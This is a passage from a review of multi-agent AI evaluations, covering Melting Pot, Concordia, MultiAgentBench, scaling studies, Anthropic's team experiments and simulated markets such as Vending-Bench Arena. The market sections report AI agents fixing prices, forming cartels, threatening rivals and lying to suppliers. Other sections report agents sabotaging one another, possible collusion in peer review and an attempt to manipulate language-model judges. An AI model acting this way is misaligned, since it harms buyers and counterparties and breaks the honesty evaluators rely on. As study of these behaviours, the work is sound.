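3. The designers separately train a second group of bots with chosen habits, such as cleaning only when others clean. This is the background population. The designers hold it out, which means that the agents under test never meet it in training.
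4. The testers put agents from both groups into the environment. In resident mode the agents under test are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
5. The testers average the reward of the agents under test. They leave out what the background bots earned.
6. They rescale this average so that 0 is the worst result and 1 the best.

An agent that acts at random usually gets the lowest score, and an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on that test, usually gets the highest. The agent being tested has not trained with the held-out population. Since the environment stays the same, a drop in score must come from the new partners. New tests are also easy to make, because designers only need to train new bots, not build a new game.

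The two modes matter because a developer cannot know how common its agents will be. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company, whose cars may be a small minority on the road at first and a majority later. The GovSim runs with a greedy newcomer were resident-mode tests in this sense.

### A worked score

In Melting Pot's version of Stag Hunt, eight players collect tokens for "stag" or "hare" and earn points when they meet. Stag is the cooperative choice and hare the safe one. Leibo and colleagues trained two versions of the same learning algorithm. "Selfish" agents learned from their own reward, and "prosocial" agents learned from the group's average reward. The average rewards were:

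| Situation | Selfish | Prosocial | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with their own group | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 | – |
| One visitor among seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| One visitor among seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 |

Among the stag players, the selfish agent's score is (34.1 − 2.7) / (65.9 − 2.7) = 0.50, and the prosocial agent's is (16.4 − 2.7) / (65.9 − 2.7) = 0.22. Among the hare players, the selfish agent scores 0.47 and the prosocial agent 0.02. A tester who watched each group play only with itself would have preferred the prosocial agents by a wide margin, even though they score lower with unfamiliar partners.

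Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. That accounts for the result among hare players but not for the poor result among stag players, who were mostly cooperating. The prosocial agents had probably also come to rely on their own group in some other way.

The 2021 version also tests groups made up entirely of copies of one agent. In a game about chemical reactions, one trained group earned 237.9 points per player, but a group of copies of one of its members earned only 1.5. The members had learned to divide the work, and none could do all of it.

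*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 tests. Agapiou and colleagues warn that the rescaled scores can mislead. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good beside it, though none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

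### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used four of these environments and drew more than 600 participants. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 held-out tests, and eight teams beat the best earlier method.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each environment instead of training its agents to cooperate. The rules included a way to tell its own agents from the background bots. High-scoring teams often left the background bots with little. In one recorded game, two agents under test removed the only outsider and then divided the territory between them.

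The scoring allowed this because it counted only the reward of the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues had already suggested measuring the background bots' reward as a second score, and Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of welfare would have been better. They also regretted ranking teams by their average, because the top two teams did very well in a few environments and badly in others.

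*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later estimated each entry's abilities from the kinds of test it did well on. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that required no cooperative skill, and some low-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. Testing with unfamiliar partners stops teams from memorising their partners, but it does not ensure that the score measures cooperation.

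### Concordia

Melting Pot's agents cannot talk, so its tests leave out promises, persuasion and bargaining in words. Concordia, a later framework from Google DeepMind, uses a written story instead of a video game. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) compares it to a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes what it wants to do in its own words. A language model acts as game master, deciding what happens and telling the agents what they observe.

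Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results of a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. It had five settings, which the organisers labelled in advance with the skills they expected each to need:

| Setting | What happens | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
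| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Workers decide whether to strike, which works only if enough join | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

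The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on their scaffolds. The final tests used times, places, group sizes and background players that the teams had not seen.

The organisers first rated all the agents across the tests using Elo, the rating system from chess. The five best entries and a simple baseline agent then played with one another in a final. The winner had come fourth in the first round, with a rating of 1564. The first-round leader, rated 1588, came last in the final by Elo, behind the baseline. On the usual Elo scale, a 24-point gap means the higher-rated player wins about 53% of the time, so their first-round ratings were nearly equal. Other ways of combining the same first-round results ranked the winner anywhere from second to thirteenth.

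Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five were clearly better than the baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in tests that needed persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest measured the intended skills, but five settings are too few to separate the effects of those skills. For example, only the reality show is labelled as needing agents to follow conventions, so we can't separate the effect of that requirement from anything else that makes the reality show hard.

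Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice tests than in the final, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to those tests. The results are also weak evidence about models of late 2026, which are far more capable than Gemma 2.

The contest seems to have had no direct successor in 2026, but related contests have appeared. *MindGames* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition in several games that test social and strategic reasoning. GLEE (2026), a competition held in August for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, had agents and people bargain, negotiate and persuade one another for prizes.

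### Who chooses the partners

An agent's score with held-out partners depends on how the tester chooses them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. An agent was trained with a varied pool of bots, but they all made onion soup because it was the quickest way to score in that kitchen. When a person who disliked onions began a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. If a tester had built the held-out population in the same way as the training pool, those partners would also have made onion soup, and the agent would have passed.

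Concordia's organisers modelled background players on common human patterns, such as the naive altruist and the stubborn bargainer. In the final, the partners were the other leading entries. The change in ranking between the two rounds shows how much the choice of partners can matter, although some of the change may be noise. Testers cannot try every line-up, and rankings can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

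Testing with people would settle part of the question, but it is expensive. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use programs that imitate human play instead. The results then depend on how well those programs imitate people. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of Hanabi, concludes from earlier work that agents' scores with other AI agents do not necessarily predict how well they cooperate with people.

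### Whether the judge is reliable

In Melting Pot, a program counts berries, so the reward is unambiguous. In Concordia, a language model decides what each action leads to, and another language-model component turns the outcome into a score. No people took part in the evaluation. Free text allows much richer tests than a payoff table, but an agent could gain by describing its action persuasively instead of choosing a better one. One entry tried to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating their stated actions in altered form. If this works on language-model opponents, it might also work on the language models that decide outcomes and scores.

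Smith and colleagues also had a language model rate the agents' fairness, empathy and other traits, and higher ratings correlated with higher scores. This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because two language models may make the same mistakes. Having people score a sample of the same games would be a stronger check. In settings such as haggling, a program could also calculate each merchant's profit from the agreed price, so the game master would only have to run the story.

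## Team tasks: groups of agents compared with one

In Concordia, each agent had its own interests. Most tests of language-model groups are simpler because the agents share one goal, such as writing a program, drafting a research proposal or finding an obscure fact on the web, and the tester scores the group's output. Such tests are easy to make, because any single-agent benchmark becomes a team task when several agents work on it together.

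The score shows how well the group did, but only a single-agent baseline can show whether forming a group helped.

### MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) has six scenarios for groups of agents. In four of them, with 100 test cases each, the agents share a goal. Agents with different specialisms write a research proposal, build a structure in the video game Minecraft, write software, or look for the cause of a database fault, where five agents each check one possible cause. In the other two scenarios, Werewolf and a bargaining game, the agents' goals conflict.

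The agents can connect in four ways:

- Star: one planner gives every worker a task and collects the results.
- Tree: a planner at the top directs lower planners, who direct the workers.
- Graph: the workers talk directly to one another.
- Chain: each agent passes its decision to the next.

On research proposals, the graph did best and used tokens most efficiently. The star's proposals were about as good. The tree used many tokens and scored worst. Having several planners discuss the plan first gave worse results than each of the other three planning methods.

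Zhu and colleagues give each group a task score for its result and a coordination score for its teamwork. A program calculates the task score in most scenarios, and a language model grades the proposals and the bargaining. A language model also sets the coordination score after reading the agents' plans and messages. A group can score high on coordination and low on the task. In the Minecraft building scenario, groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, but a task score of 0.21 out of 100. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 for the task.

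Each task also has milestones, and a language model notes which agents contributed to each one. With N agents and M milestones, of which agent j contributed to n_j, the milestone score is (n_1 + … + n_N) / (N × M). If a task has ten milestones, a single agent that reaches all of them scores 100%. Five agents that reach two each also finish the task but score 10 / (5 × 10), or 20%. The formula therefore penalises teams for dividing up the work, even though that is a main reason to use a team.

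Zhu and colleagues tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research proposals, and the milestone score fell as the team grew. They attributed the drop to more complicated collaboration, but the score's formula could produce it by itself. The coordination score jumped between one agent and three, and that rise may also come from the scoring rules, which give zero for communication when nobody sends a message. The task score, the only one of the three without such a built-in effect, rose gradually.

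Their main results compare five models, all now several generations old, in the same group arrangement, so they show which model makes the best team but not whether a team does better than a single agent.

### Where groups go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents. The groups failed 41% to 86.7% of the time, depending on the framework.

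Six experts first read 150 traces and worked out a list of 14 types of failure. Their labels agreed at 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. The failures fall into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | An agent repeats a finished step, or does not know when to stop | About 44% |
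| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another told it, or does not ask for missing information | About 32% |
| Verification | The group stops too early, or approves a faulty result | About 24% |

Some later texts give other figures. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier set of just over 200 traces.

An agent working alone can also repeat a step, stop too early or fail to check its work. Only failures in the middle category clearly need a second agent, and they make up about a third of the total. Cemri and colleagues did not compare the groups' failures with one agent's failures on the same tasks, so the shares cannot be used to work out how many failures the groups caused. Two of the repairs they tried raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%, which is useful but small next to the failure rates.

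*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a more detailed list of communication failures. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show whether agents in successful runs ignore one another's questions just as often. If they do, ignored questions are not what makes groups fail.

### Why the token budget has to match

Comparing five agents that have 500,000 tokens between them with one agent that has 100,000 measures the effect of the extra tokens together with the effect of teamwork. Suppose one agent using 100,000 tokens answers a hard search question correctly 30% of the time. If five such agents try the question separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A group that can recognise a right answer would then do far better than the single agent, even though its members never helped one another. One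 agent with 500,000 tokens could have made the same five attempts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, argue that earlier comparisons also varied the prompts and tools. They gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools and the same budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all.

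They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without checking them. A centralised group has an orchestrator that divides up the task and checks what comes back. In a decentralised group, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid group has an orchestrator and lets the agents message one another as well. The table gives the change in success rate relative to one agent, so +80.8% in the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%:

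| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | A junior analyst's research | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on the command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
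| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Using a group had an average effect of −0.3% across all benchmarks and arrangements. Results varied very widely, and judging by the table, much of the variation seems to come from the structure of the task. A financial question divides naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third studies operations. In crafting, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and finished in three turns. A centralised group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, though every agent could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took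 no time.

The messages also use up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. Divided evenly, 4,800 tokens give the single agent about 670 tokens per turn, the centralised group 170 and the hybrid group 110, which leaves it little room to reason.

### How far the scaling study reaches

Kim and colleagues conclude that groups stop helping once one agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success from quantities such as the single agent's score, the number of tools and the number of agents. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for guessing. The 45% rule has weaker support. It rests on a term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. That term was significant at first (p = 0.004), but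 not after they corrected for testing many terms at once, or after they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score on its own remained significant after both corrections, but this shows only that groups do better on tasks where one agent also does well. The rule did match 94% of cases in a separate check on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, though with 20 tasks per combination, each score there is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

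*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures, the paper's best known, estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, based on token counts in the traces. The difference in final results is much smaller. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of attempts, 1.18 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53.4%.

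Adding agents did not keep improving results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents and were worse at nine. Decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best size for web development at about eight agents, because each agent uses the fewest tokens at that size. However, the group's total token use still rises with every agent added. If one agent needs 100 tokens and eight need 40 each, use per agent falls by 60% but the total more than triples.

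The study's budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny by the standards of 2026, when a developer may allow an agent a million, and messages between agents crowd out reasoning almost immediately. The study is good evidence that a group wastes effort on a sequential task, but weaker evidence about where the break-even point lies for agents with tokens to spare.

### Finding security flaws with 45 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which 45 copies of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own computer, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and assigned each one a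 section of code to search.

The team found 266 flaws on 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 on 6.5 million. Most of the difference comes from the budget and from where the agents could look:

| Measure | Team of 45 | Independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws in the core code, per million tokens | About 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

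The last row reflects that the independent agents searched only the core code of each project. Roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. On the core code alone, Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per flaw. The remaining ratio of 1.5 is rough because it is based on only 21 flaws on one side and counts all the team's tokens, including those used outside the core code.

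The team and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common. The team missed nine that the independent agents found, but it also found some that they missed, so running both methods would have found more than either alone. The team's agents also built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Their main advantage may have been choosing for themselves where to search.

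However, the design cannot separate the effect of that freedom from the effect of teamwork, because the two groups differed in both. A cleaner test would add 45 agents with the same prompt and the same freedom to search anywhere, but no forum. If they found about 266 flaws on 27 million tokens, the forum made no difference. If many of them reported the same easy flaws, the forum was probably worth the tokens it used, because it spread the agents out. The model also mattered, since a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

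### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

An agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's search, but software development is harder to divide because one agent's change can break code that another depends on. Anthropic therefore had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models and three prompts. One prompt only told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive.

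The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for a person to play, and their controls were baffling. Since the games' quality did not distinguish good groups from bad ones, Anthropic measured how the agents worked. The first measure was the share of pull requests that the group merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code that takes effect only when someone merges it. The second measure was code sharing, or how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, with more weight on files that the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

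The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files, so their changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The share merged fell steeply as the group grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing code.

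Merged changes alone would suggest that Opus 4.8 had solved a coordination problem that it had mostly avoided. Avoiding overlap can be sensible, and companies often assign each part of a program to one team. The experiment does not show which approach produces better software, because no group produced good software. Anthropic also did not compare the groups with one agent on the same budget.

### Orchestrators and subagents

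Many commercial systems use a simpler arrangement, in which an orchestrator hands out parts of a task to subagents and combines their answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test of this on hard search questions. The orchestrator could not search the web itself, so it had to divide the question, delegate the parts and reconcile answers that might disagree:

| Orchestrator | Subagents | Score |
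|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 4.5 working alone) | None | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Upgrading the orchestrator raised scores more than upgrading the subagents. With Sonnet 4.5 subagents, an Opus 4.5 orchestrator scored 19 points more than a Sonnet 4.5 one. Under an Opus 4.5 orchestrator, changing the subagents from Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to Opus 4.5 added about five points. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong subagents under a weak orchestrator beat weak subagents under a strong one in all three model families. The two studies used different questions and budgets, so neither result settles which role needs the better model.

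The gain from 74.8% to 92.3% does not isolate the effect of teamwork either. Each subagent uses its own tokens, as in the example of the five searchers, and the comparison does not hold the total number of tokens constant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closer to a fair comparison. Anthropic tested two arrangements. In the first, a team of 5 or 10 agents, one of them the lead, all saw the whole task and could message one another. In the second, a lead agent could start any number of subagents, each of which saw only the lead's instructions. Each agent in both arrangements had a limit of one million tokens. The baselines included a single agent with a limit of 10 million, the combined limit of a ten-agent team.

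On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. It was also 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with 10 million tokens. The team of five was 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little time. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that teams also outscored single agents with other models, by 93.3% to 88.0% for Mythos 5 and by 88.5% to 84.3% for Opus 4.8. All these single agents scored far above 45%, so the threshold Kim and colleagues found does not hold when agents have much larger token budgets and the group is allowed to use more tokens than the single agent.

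Anthropic also used ProgramBench, in which agents receive a finished program and its documentation and must rewrite the program without seeing its source code. A team of five agents reached a score of 0.6 2.2 times as fast as one agent. This speed-up is smaller than on BrowseComp, perhaps because writing a program is harder to divide among agents than searching the web. The lead agent with subagents was slower than the team for most of the run but reached the highest final score.

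In the cards' results, the groups finished faster than single agents but used more tokens. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts at fixed processing rates, plus the time the tools took, so that differences in server load would not affect the comparison. The figures are therefore useful for comparing arrangements but do not predict how long a customer would wait. They also come from an unreleased configuration of Opus 5, and every team consisted of copies of one model.

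### Agents with opposed goals

In a team task, every agent does well when the group does well, so none gains by hiding a finding or taking more than a fair share. Most failures are therefore failures of skill or organisation. Team tasks can reveal miscoordination but not conflict, and they are a poor way to look for collusion. Agents that review one another's work could agree to approve bad work, and a tester who scored only the finished product might never notice. In the search for security flaws, the separate agent that judged each report guarded against this, but the experiment did not measure whether any agents tried to collude.

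MultiAgentBench includes two scenarios with conflicting goals, but their results reveal little about how models behave towards rivals. In the bargaining game, the five models' task scores all fell between 71.7 and 74.5, too close to distinguish fair negotiators from ruthless ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their competitive scenarios leave out repeated play and negotiations among several parties.

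Agents that work well together can still behave badly when their goals conflict. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents rarely collided in the game-building test, but in another experiment in the same post, copies of these models sabotaged one another's work when given incompatible instructions for the same software.

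## Simulated markets

Agents in a market have opposed interests even when no one writes a conflict into their instructions. Sellers of the same product all gain if prices stay high, but each gains even more by undercutting the rest. If the sellers cooperate to keep prices high, buyers pay more. Simulated markets are therefore a natural place to look for collusion, which team tasks rarely reveal.

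### Pricing games

The simplest model of price competition is the Bertrand game. Every seller offers the same product and sets a price, and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose the product costs every seller $10 and 100 buyers will pay up to $15 each. If three sellers all charge $15, they split the buyers and earn about $167 each. A seller who drops to $14.99 takes every buyer and earns $499. The others then have to undercut in turn, until the price is barely above $10 and another cut gains nothing.

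If the game repeats, the sellers can punish a price cut by dropping to $10 permanently. Let δ be the chance that another round follows and n the number of sellers. Keeping the high price is then at least as profitable as cutting it when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. So in theory, larger groups find it harder to keep prices high.

Anthropic ran this game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, when one of them pointed out that a price war would cost everyone their margin and offered to divide up the market. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

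The messages are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers in perfect competition also charge the same price, which equals their cost. The strength of the price evidence depends on how far the price stayed above 10, but Anthropic reports neither that figure nor the number of games. Anthropic links the result to the similarity of its agents, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. This can also hurt them, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, where the copies all defected at the same moment and lowered their own rewards. Sellers running different models might find it harder to match prices without talking.

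Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, measured how far prices rose. The two sellers in their main experiment had slightly different products, so a seller who charged a little more lost some buyers but not all of them. In such a market, economists can calculate the price that competing sellers would reach and the higher price that a single owner of both firms would choose. The researchers first gave each model a monopoly to see whether it could set a sensible price. GPT-4 could, while weaker models of the time mostly failed.

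In one experiment, two GPT-4 agents acted as competing sellers for 300 rounds. They could not message each other, but each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for later rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, so buyers paid more.

How much more the agents charged depended on the wording of their instructions. Both versions asked for the highest long-run profit. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Agents given the first version charged higher prices, and their notes showed that this was partly to avoid starting a price war. Neither version mentioned collusion, so a shop owner could write the first one in good faith and end up with a cartel price. Competition authorities would struggle to act, because the law in many countries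 prohibits agreements between sellers, and these sellers never made one. The German petrol stations that Hammond and colleagues describe pose the same problem, though their software is much simpler.

### How Vending-Bench works

A seller in a pricing game makes one decision per round. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses, built a market that requires many more decisions. The company began with a single-agent benchmark, which *Vending-Bench 2* describes.

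One agent receives $500 and has a simulated year to run a vending machine. It searches for suppliers online and orders by email. The goods arrive in a storeroom, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after the agent has agreed to buy. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

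The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, which makes repetition expensive. The public leaderboard averages five runs per model. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of $2,094 for Opus 5, so the order of the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

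### What the Arena adds

Vending-Bench Arena puts several vending machines at the same location, each run by its own agent. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which makes the Arena a Bertrand game with a supply chain. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July games knew their rivals were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms and could not tell which models they faced.

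Agents can also report a rival to the management for unfair behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) states that in July every such report received the same automated reply and nobody intervened. An agent that noticed this had little reason to fear punishment.

Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance and averages the results over the games that a line-up plays. One line-up played five games in June, another played six in July and a third played four in September.

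### Arena results in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and organised a price cartel. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals, and that they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 used its arrangement with one rival to win over another.

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) repeats a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports his account of GPT-5.5, reporting that the prices the model quoted to suppliers were real.

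*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, losing in the Arena to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found none of the lying or attempts to control rivals that it had seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one game it joined a price-fixing agreement, raised its main drinks prices by about 34% and noted that the collusion was holding. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they sold below the agreed price.

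Opus 4.8 was also easy to cheat. It sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership", and it accepted prices about twice as high. Memory may have been part of the problem. At the "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the lower "High" setting, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often, and it earned less.

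Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 offers another explanation. Training the model to resist adversarial agents had come with misconduct in the Arena, which went away when Anthropic removed that training. The removal also fits with Opus 4.8's weakness against fraudulent suppliers. A model that learns to expect bad faith may also learn to act in bad faith, and a developer that wants only the first effect has to find a way to separate them. Removing one kind of training and observing the change in behaviour gives better evidence of a cause than comparing models from different generations. However, Andon Labs still found price-fixing in Opus 4.8, so removing the training did not eliminate all misconduct.

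Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games played in June, in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and finished behind both. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in 24 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test. The emails also suggest that Fable 5 colludes more. It sent about six times as many to other agents, and more than twice the share of them concerned coordination, which comes to roughly twelve times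 as many coordination emails or more.

In July, Opus 5 played six games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400 on average, while Opus 5 earned about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every game. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655.

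Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five solo runs. In the Arena competition, it finished second with about $4,000 less. TechRepublic and Vending Times both mistakenly present $11,182 as its competition result, and Vending Times adds that it was the highest balance.

Andon Labs' games in September had Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 as rivals, and nobody colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. The table sets the two kinds of score side by side:

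| Model | Month | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | About $7,400 | −23% |
| Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | About $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Rivals reduced every model's income, but by different amounts, and Opus 5 lost the advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol it had when working alone. Arena scores from different months are not comparable, because a model's balance depends on which other models were selling. GPT-6 Sol's balance of $10,530 might have been much lower if it had competed against copies of itself.

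### What the Arena can and cannot isolate

Much of the misconduct in these reports does not require a rival. All three models in the September tests lied to suppliers, and some examples come from runs in which the model worked alone. In one of these, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule excludes ordinary memory errors.

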